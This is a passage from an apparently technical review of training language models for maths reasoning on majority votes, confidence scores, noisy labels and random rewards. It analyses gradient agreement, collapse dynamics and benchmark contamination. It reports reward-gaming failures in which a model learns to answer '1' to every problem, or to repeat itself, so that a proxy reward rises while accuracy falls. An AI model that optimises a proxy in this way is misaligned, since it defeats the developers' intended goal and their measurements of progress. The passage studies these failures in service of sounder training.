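The narrower claim treats each question as if it had its own model. GRPO instead adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and makes one change to parameters that all of them share. Wilson and colleagues therefore compare whole updates. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the update that a batch of responses produces with true labels, and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update that the same responses produce with majority votes. The two can differ only because of questions where the majority is wrong. The vote's update splits into two parts:

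$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The first part points along the true-label update, and β is the fraction of that update missing from the vote-based update. A positive β acts much like a lower learning rate. The second part, $E_\perp$, is perpendicular to the true-label update, and only this part changes the direction of training. Its size relative to the true-label update is $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert$.

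Whether R is small depends on how the errors add up. A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions have a sum only about 10 times as long as one of them, because they partly cancel. If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as long. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average alignment ρ (roughly, the average cosine of the angle between two of them), the general formula is

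$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)$$

Applying it to both the errors and the true-label gradients gives

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and the subscripts e and g stand for the errors and the true-label gradients. Suppose that half of all votes are wrong, that errors and true gradients are equally long, and that the true gradients have an alignment of 0.02. The sideways part then has these sizes relative to the true-label update:

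| Questions in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | Errors shared (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

If the errors are unrelated, a large enough batch can make the sideways part arbitrarily small, even though half the votes are wrong. But the sideways part never falls below 0.50, however large the batch, when the errors are shared, which means they push the model the same way on many questions.

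Random flips are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each true reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant ε, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$, where $G_{\text{true}}$ is the expected update under the true rewards. When ε is below one half, random flips therefore shrink the expected update without changing its direction. The factor 1 − 2ε is also Youden's index for a verifier with these random errors.

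### How closely the two updates agree

To find out whether a vote's errors are unrelated, Wilson and colleagues computed each response's gradient and compressed it to about 65,000 numbers. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so the researchers could recalculate the update under any reward without drawing new samples.

A direct comparison of the two updates would be hard to interpret, because even two true-label updates from different questions point in rather different directions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared the vote's update on one half with the true-label update on the other, using the comparison of two true-label updates as the benchmark. Correcting for the noise in both gives an estimate of the cosine that unlimited questions would produce. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite, although sampling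 error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Model, before training | True labels with true labels | Vote with true labels | Corrected agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

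On all five models, the expected vote update points in the same direction as the true-label update, within measurement error. The cosine between the two updates averages 0.5 to 0.6 for a single question, so the agreement comes from adding questions together. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vote's errors on different questions had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards. The true-label gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong.

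A wrong vote also has little influence on its own question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. By a first-order estimate, the update from the majority votes still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

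### Random errors, length errors and a reward model

The next comparison applies different rewards to the same set of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Flips by length reject the longest correct responses and reward the shortest wrong ones. Self-certainty is a confidence reward that increases as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. "Length-controlled" means the researchers removed the effect of response length.

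| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Alignment of errors across questions (× 1,000) | Agreement with true-label update |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| True labels, 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 48.3 | 0.77 |
| True labels, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.29 |
| True labels, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 0.997 |
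| Learned reward model | not defined | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, length-controlled | not defined | 41.6 | 0.969 |

Random and length-based flips at the same 20 percent rate give almost opposite results. Length-based flips at only 10 percent already lower the agreement to 0.77, so the vote's low error rate doesn't explain its high agreement. At 30 percent, length-based flips turn the update slightly away from the true-label direction, although most individual rewards are still correct.

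The learned reward model's errors are the most strongly shared in the table, yet it agrees with true labels almost as well as the vote does. This is possible because a shared error turns the update only through its part perpendicular to the true direction. A reward that was always exactly twice the true one would count as having a large shared error, but it would do no harm. An agreement of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, so the perpendicular part of the update is about a fifth as large as the part in the true direction. With 20 percent of labels flipped by length, the angle is 73 degrees and the perpendicular part is more than three times as large as the part in the true direction. Presumably the reward model gives higher scores to complete, confident solutions on every question, and in this model's output such solutions are more often right.

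Egashira and colleagues tested a similar idea in full training runs. They define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average true-label advantage of the outputs that contain it, which is positive when those outputs are right more often than the model's other answers. They then trained separate OLMo3-7B models, each with a verifier that also rewarded any output containing a chosen phrase. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12 percent of the original outputs and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. The model rewarded for using it ended with 68 percent of its answers right. "Reason step by" was about equally common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model rewarded for using that phrase ended with 2 percent right because it repeated the prompt instead of answering.

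Even the favourable phrase did harm, since the model reaches about 90 percent with a clean verifier. Once every output contains the phrase, right and wrong answers earn the same reward. The reward model's 0.982 likewise applies only to responses that had not been optimised against it.

Full training runs mostly confirm that random errors are tolerable. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that reversed every reward on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But in the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30 percent of the questions, so the expected direction of the update isn't enough to predict the outcome of a run.

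### Gains on questions outside the training set

If the other questions in a batch can outweigh a wrong vote, training should correct some majorities on questions it never uses. Wilson and colleagues tested this by training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on votes and then drawing 64 answers to each of 134 hard MATH-500 problems. The majority was wrong on 66 of these problems at the start, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66. That is 20 percent, compared with 7 percent from resampling alone. The majority changed from right to wrong on three of the other 68 problems.

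In a more extreme test, He and colleagues trained almost exclusively on wrong answers. They took six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on each one separately, again using confidence, not a vote, as the reward. In these runs, two other problems changed from wrong to right. The same two had become right when the model trained on them directly, which suggests that they were unusually easy to correct.

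Their second experiment used real votes. They selected 32 problems on which a vote of 64 samples was wrong and the winning answer had more than 40 percent of the samples. At a few early training steps, at most one or two of the 32 votes were right, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

Cancellation can't explain this second result, because the batch contained almost no right votes to outweigh the wrong ones. The wrong votes must have pushed the model in a useful direction. The gradient measurements also suggest this, since on questions with a wrong majority, the vote's gradients also share a direction, at least as strongly as the true-label gradients do.

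Part of that shared direction may be toward finishing with an answer that the software can read. A response without one scores zero under both the vote and the answer key. In the true-label run of Wilson and colleagues, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67 percent at the first step to 84 percent at step 10, then fell to 75 percent at step 20. The alignment of true-label gradients, which they measured in the vote run on questions with a right majority, moved the opposite way, from 0.022 to 0.007 and then to 0.028. They don't explain the dip at step 10. Three checkpoints from two different runs can't establish a connection, but a shared push toward readable answers would explain some of the agreement between votes and true labels without any knowledge of which answers are right. It might also explain some of the 13 corrected majorities, if right solutions had previously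 ended without a readable answer.

### Training on labels that are often wrong

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found related evidence when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 problems. They replaced half of the labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Early in training, the majority answer's accuracy rose about as fast on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind.

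Their theory attributes the early gains to shared parameters. Let γ measure how much reinforcing the right answer on a correctly labelled problem helps the right answer on a mislabelled one, and let $G_c$ and $G_n$ be the average sizes of the advantages on the two kinds of problem. Right answers gain ground on mislabelled problems as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

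If the advantages were equal and γ were 0.5, the limit would be one third. The theorem assumes that the right answer starts more probable than the wrong label, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most for voting, where a wrong answer is already the most probable.

Benchmark scores fell slowly and then sharply as the share of wrong labels rose. The untrained model averaged 24.8 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised the average to 38.2 percent with 10 percent wrong labels, 35.5 percent with 50 percent wrong, and 35.0 percent with 70 percent wrong. With 90 percent wrong labels, the average dropped to 21.7 percent, below that of the untrained model. Majority-vote training without any labels reached 36.9 percent, slightly better than training with half of the labels wrong.

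Yang and colleagues then used votes to repair the labels. After an early phase of ordinary training, they replaced a label with the majority answer if that answer had stayed the same over time and its share of the samples was rising. More than 90 percent of the replacement labels were right. When half of the original labels were wrong, the average rose from 35.5 to 41.9 percent.

A wrong label, like a wrong entry in an answer key, does little damage if the model never produces that wrong answer. This may explain much of the tolerance for wrong labels in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Its wrong labels were correct answers with small random changes, and training still worked well when 60 percent of all labels were wrong. When 90 percent were wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled example,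 even though about 120 correct labels remained.

Wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes are a harder test. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of labels wrong, but a Llama model learned wrong mathematics answers almost as fast as right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of such errors. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the drop in scores across five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong labels to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Errors that cancel within one batch can still add up when the model is trained on the same wrong label repeatedly.

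### One question or a whole batch

The single-problem and whole-batch accounts describe different effects of the same training, and neither covers all the results:

| | Single-problem account | Whole-batch account |
|---|---|---|
| What it follows | The probabilities of the answers to one question | The sum of the updates from many questions |
| Effect of a wrong vote | Strengthens the wrong answer | Mostly cancels against other errors, unless they share a direction |
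| What it explains | Single answers catching up with the vote; 22 of 25 problems keeping their preferred answer | Corrected majorities on unseen questions; tolerance of random flips |
| What it leaves open | Why training on some questions improves others | Why true labels lead to a better model in the end |

The effects of wrong votes are more likely to cancel out when a developer trains on large batches of fresh, varied questions. Training repeatedly on a few questions gives each wrong vote more influence over the model's answer to the question it was cast on.

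### Why true labels still end ahead

The whole-batch evidence comes mainly from measurements at fixed parameters. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 26 steps, and drew their conclusions at step 20, when the vote still delivered 98 percent of the true-label update, with a sideways deviation of 14 degrees on the same batch. The labels had to come from the current model. When the untrained model voted instead, the majority was right almost as often (on 33 percent of questions, compared with 35), but the vote delivered only 63 percent of the true-label update.

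The vote's errors also accumulate a little from step to step. Over steps 3 to 11, its errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for true-label gradients. The sum of the vote's errors grew as the number of steps to the power 0.59, whereas unrelated errors would have given a power of about 0.54. The difference is small but statistically clear, and nine steps are too few to show how large it becomes in a long run.

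The comparison also leaves out questions whose samples were all right or all wrong (92 of the 256 in the main batch), because true labels give no update on them. When all the samples are wrong, a vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. Including all 256 questions hardly changed the estimated agreement in direction, at 0.985, but increased the sideways part from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update.

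On the full MATH-500 set, maj@64 started at 74.7 percent and rose after 20 steps of training to 77.2 percent with votes and 84.5 percent with true labels, so votes delivered only about a quarter of the true-label gain. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap at step 10, so too small a batch is unlikely to be the cause. For single answers, votes delivered about 90 percent of the true-label gain (23.7 points compared with 26.2). In those 20 steps, the model trained on votes mostly learned to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

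## Why training on majority votes collapses

Training on majority votes usually collapses over hundreds or thousands of steps, far longer than Wilson and colleagues' run, meaning that the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

### One answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a complete collapse in a run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO set of about 17,000 competition problems, using the majority answer among 32 samples as each problem's label. At first, accuracy on three held-out competition sets rose about as fast as in a run with true labels. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about three quarters of the true-label run's final score, and then fell while the true-label run kept improving.

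By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every problem, along with a few stray words. One problem asks how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5. The untrained model started to reason about which squares qualify. The trained model wrote "espionage" and then a boxed 1. (The right answer is 8.)

A model that always answers 1 gets the full reward, because its samples always agree. A model that solved every problem every time would get the same reward, but that is much harder to learn. Once a model has collapsed, every advantage is zero, so training cannot move it out of that state.

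Similar failures occur with other models and subjects. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on majority votes on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Of the models compared, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics benefited from majority voting.

### How a vote strengthens its own winner

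He and colleagues derive what repeated voting does to a single question. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus b times the KL divergence from the old policy, a measure of how far the new policy has moved. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/b}$, where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, a winning answer with a total probability of p therefore moves to

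$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/b}$. With b = 1, a winning answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether or not it is right. This assumes that each round trains to its optimum and the next round starts from the resulting policy.

He et al. prove this under two assumptions. The same answer must win every vote, and each update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The winning answer's probability then converges to 1, and the gap between it and 1 eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. That factor is $e^{-1/b}$ only if every update reaches the optimum. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the first majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as before training.

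To check the assumptions, the researchers trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples and had more than 98 percent after 50 steps, and no winner changed. An ordinary run uses far fewer samples per vote, and with only eight, a close runner-up can easily win some of the votes.

The theorem explains why the model becomes certain, but not why it collapses to one answer for every question. If every question kept its first majority answer, accuracy would end at the level of the first vote, which is usually an improvement. He and colleagues attribute collapse to questions where the model's confidence doesn't match correctness. Such questions can limit the gains or cause some losses, but a model that answers 1 to everything has also lost correct majority answers. So in those runs, the assumption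 that the same answer keeps winning must have failed on many questions.

### Early gains, then decline

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the DAPO problems, with eight samples per question and no KL penalty. On three competition benchmarks, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true labels. Later the reward kept rising, but benchmark accuracy and the share of responses that received the correct reward both fell.

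They then varied the training recipe to see whether a poor choice of settings was to blame.

| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Samples per vote | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, none in one pass through the data |
| Updates per batch of 64 questions | With 64 small updates, collapse within 20 steps; with a single update, the most stable training |
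| Sampling temperature | At 0.6 or 0.8, unstable early on; at 1.2, stable for longer but with a lower peak |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more erratic training |

Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Collapse came sooner with more samples per vote. He et al. suggest that a larger vote, though less likely to miss the model's most common answer, also pushes the model harder towards that answer. Many small updates do harm for a different reason: the later updates in a batch use votes from an earlier version of the policy, so the rewards no longer match the model being trained.

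He et al. trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while true accuracy fell. The pattern held each time when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds.

A model trained on few problems soon gives the same answer to each one every time, which leaves GRPO with no differing answers to compare. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gives this explanation for why a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 levelled off without collapsing. He and colleagues add that the model seems to memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was half as large for the policy trained on 32 problems as for the one trained on 512. But 600 steps are too few to show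 that a small set prevents collapse indefinitely, since the most stable run on the full set didn't collapse until about step 1,000.

### Rewards for the model's own confidence

A majority vote at least compares the final answers of several attempts, while confidence rewards, a form of generator echo, use only the probabilities the model assigned while writing a response. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the response, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over the token at position t, and $\pi_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token it wrote there. H is entropy (the spread of a distribution), and U is the distribution that makes every token equally likely.

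| Reward | Formula | Failure in He and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline |

The first two failures follow from how the probability reward is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003, so the reward favours stopping early. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but rewards repetition. If the 100-token response goes on to repeat itself for another 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.94, which raises the reward even though the extra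 text adds nothing new.

Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly in these runs, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that, under other conditions, self-certainty led to collapse in every combination of model and subject tested.

Majority voting compares only final answers, so it doesn't directly reward padding or brevity. But it can reward a model for giving the same final answer to many different questions.

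### Why more problems make it worse

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains the effect of the number of problems by comparing how quickly the model learns about each problem with how quickly it learns about all of them at once. Training rewards a tendency common to all answers, such as a preference for the number 1, on every problem, but it rewards a preference for a particular answer to one problem only when that problem comes up.

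Ding's simplest model has N problems with two possible answers each, plus and minus. The log-odds of "plus" on problem i are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. With votes of three samples, the average push on a problem's log-odds is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where p is the probability of "plus". The push always favours the leading answer. With a learning rate of η, the log-odds then change at the rate

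$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The problem's own term is divided by N because training visits each problem only 1/N of the time. The shared term isn't, because every visit to any problem moves v.

If half the problems lean towards plus and half lean equally strongly towards minus, the pushes cancel and $\langle F\rangle$ is zero. But this balance is unstable while the preferences are weak. If one problem has a 62 percent preference for plus and another has a 62 percent preference for minus, a small shared shift towards plus might change these preferences to 67 and 57 percent. The first problem's push towards plus is then 0.075, while the second's push towards minus is only 0.036. The difference moves v further towards plus, which widens the gap again.

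This feedback lasts until the leading answers reach about 79 percent. Above that level, the push from a problem weakens as the model becomes more confident on it, so a small shift dies away. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model becomes confident on the problems before the shared shift overturns the ones that lean the other way. Becoming confident takes time proportional to the number of problems, N, but the shift's growth rate doesn't depend on N, so the shift has longer to grow when there are more problems.

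By the time the problems reach 79 percent, the shift has grown by a factor of $e^{\lambda^2 N G}$. Here $G = \ln(F^\star/F_0)$, where $F_0$ is the push at the starting level of confidence and $F^\star$ is the push at 79 percent, where it is strongest. If random sampling creates an initial shift of size δ, the critical number of problems is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

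Doubling the strength of the shared influence thus cuts the number of problems that training can tolerate to about a quarter. Starting with a less confident model, which has a larger G, also lowers this number. The size of the initial shift matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm.

The theory could explain why training eventually collapses even though Wilson and colleagues found that the vote's errors on different questions had almost no direction in common. A shared error can start tiny and still grow exponentially.

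### Simulations and a small network

Ding tested the formula in simulations with random sampling, actual votes and small batches. With λ = 0.1 and a starting preference of 62 percent, the threshold was about 536 problems. The first votes were right on 80 percent of problems, and accuracy stayed near that level below the threshold. Above it, the reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. As λ fell from 0.28 to 0.035, the threshold rose from 60 problems to 5,750, close to the predicted rate. When the starting preference was above 79 percent on every problem, no answer changed, even in runs ten times longer.

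The theory predicts how the threshold changes, but the threshold's absolute value depends on δ, which is hard to estimate. Ding therefore replaced $\ln(1/\delta)$ with a constant of about 2.6, fitted to the simulations, and it worked reasonably well across the other settings.

Ding's model fits experiments on language models less well on the number of samples per vote. In the simulations with GRPO, training with votes of 16 samples tolerated about 1,560 problems, compared with only about 550 for votes of 3. In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed sooner with votes of 16 or 32 samples than with votes of 8. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns the number of problems and the second the number of steps, but Ding's model doesn't account for the faster collapse.

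Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with true labels, the networks were right 82 to 92 percent of the time. Ding then trained them on their own votes in 924 runs. One ordinary network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

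Ding changed the network's design to test whether the shared tendency was the cause. The new version processes the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels any push that affects all inputs equally. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias at least as strong as the effect of training on a problem's own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

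Training the modified network on one problem still made it more confident in its current answers to the others, whatever those answers were. In an extended version of the formula, this effect prevents collapse for any number of problems if it is strong enough.

Ding was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. For each of 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, Ding estimated the probability of collapse from measurements of the network before it was trained on votes. The estimate and the observed frequency fell on the same side of 50 percent in 71 percent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. The estimates did rank the runs by risk, with an AUROC of 0.87, but they were far too low, averaging 46 percent when 71 percent of runs collapsed. The theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift for one confident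 network, but that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

Part of the reason is that the influences between problems change during training. In one network, the protective influence fell to about a sixth of its initial strength during the first pass through the data. But the ordinary networks changed much less, so their unexpected collapses must have another cause. Ding did not test any pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible explanation for He and colleagues' threshold between 128 and 512 problems, but it hasn't predicted that number.

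### Remedies and their costs

A KL penalty can delay the collapse, but one strong enough to hold back wrong answers would hold back right ones equally. By He and colleagues' formula, a winning answer that starts with probability 0.40 cannot rise above 0.64 if the reference model stays fixed and b is 1. But b was 0.005 in their experiment, so the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. This probably explains why the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The run that ended in the answer 1 had an even smaller penalty, 0.001.

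Stopping early is more practical. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, and a labelled sample of 1 percent of the training problems was enough to find that step. Stopping there keeps the gains made before the collapse, but it requires some labels and gives up the further improvement that training on true labels would have brought.

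Fixing the votes before training removes the incentive to answer 1 to every problem. The untrained model votes once on each problem and those labels never change, so answering 1 earns a reward only where the original vote was 1. In the same paper, this kept training stable and gave accuracy comparable to that of continually updated votes. But a wrong label stays wrong, even after the model has learned enough to correct it. Fixed labels also may not prevent collapse if the responses are fixed too. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates on a single set of responses and votes, accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

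Training on easier problems also helped. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* kept the third of the DAPO problems with the highest pass rates or, in a version that needs no labels, the largest majorities. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and held-out accuracy was comparable to training on the full set with true labels. This agrees with Ding's theory, in which problems the model answers confidently resist a shared shift. But the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the paper warns that collapse could still occur with more training.

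Ding tried a more direct remedy, a bonus for keeping the answers varied across problems. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs without the bonus ended with nearly the same answer to every problem, while none of the 24 runs with a large enough bonus did. Accuracy still fell to about chance, because the network gave plus and minus equally often but by a rule unrelated to the sums. The bonus had blocked one shared direction, and another took over. The method also relies on the true answers being roughly balanced, which they aren't in many problem sets.

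Preparing the model before reinforcement learning can also help. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on majority votes did not improve an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It did improve the base version after that model had been fine-tuned on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning, and the improvement was larger if the model had also trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not produce these gains. The fine-tuning data included only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so this remedy relies on information about correctness from outside the votes.

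## Telling the reward's contribution from what the model could already do

Fine-tuning on worked solutions let a Llama model learn from majority votes that had not helped it before. The reward was the same both times, so a rise in accuracy depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

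*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards. (This is a different Shao from the one who co-wrote *DeepSeekMath-V2*.) The untrained model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500. The last column uses a higher estimate of that score, which the section on answer format explains.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in points over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
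|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | The right answer | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most frequent answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong labels | A wrong answer that had won the vote | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | Anything inside an answer box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, which has a Youden's index of zero, produced about three quarters of the gain from true labels. Wrong labels, which never rewarded a right answer, produced a larger gain than the coin toss. Both rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. The OLMo2 models, for example, improved substantially only with true labels.

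Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect of random or wrong rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code even though it can't run it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output (10.8166...) and correctly answered 3√13. Before training, 65 percent of its responses contained code, and 61 percent of those were correct, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Training with these rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90 percent or more.

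Part of this gain was possible without training. When the researchers made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

It is less clear why a random reward would favour code. GRPO's advantages average zero under a random reward, so the expected update should be zero too. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the average push is down. Below the lower limit, the average push is up. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.5 can reach both limits, at 0.6 and 0.4. A token with probability 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so only the upward correction ever applies.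 Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely, including those that begin a program.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced the same rise within 650 steps. But the unclipped runs varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the clipping effect and concludes that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. It also reports gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts the view that only Qwen-Math models benefit. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

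The prompt can also affect the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The paper's explanation is that the instruction brings out behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

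### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen models had seen the test questions during pretraining, a problem called contamination. They gave models the first part of each question and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 and then answered it correctly.

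| Benchmark | Questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed word for word from the first 60% | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Exact answers were too rare to reward, so the correct reward was based on how close each answer was to the true value. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat its own best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step calculations, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

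The partial questions are strong evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains. Its long sums with decimal answers are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new. A habit of writing solutions as code may help with a geometry problem but not with a ten-step calculation that the model must do without tools. New competition problems are a closer comparison, and random rewards did poorly on those too. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards other than true labels changed the AIME 2025 score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, whereas random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. However, each set has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

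### Answer format and prompts

A checker can mark a right answer wrong because it fails to find the answer in the model's output. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a step in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code that addresses this problem for multiple-choice questions. If the usual extraction doesn't return a letter from A to E, the code looks for one elsewhere in the text. A model that hasn't learned the answer format would score higher with this step than without it.

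The format reward in the first table tests how much a model can gain in this way, because the model receives it for any answer box, whatever is inside. It raised the score by 13.8 points, nearly half the gain from true labels. Wu and colleagues found a related problem with the chat template, the fixed markers that developers put around a user's message. The template substantially lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template.

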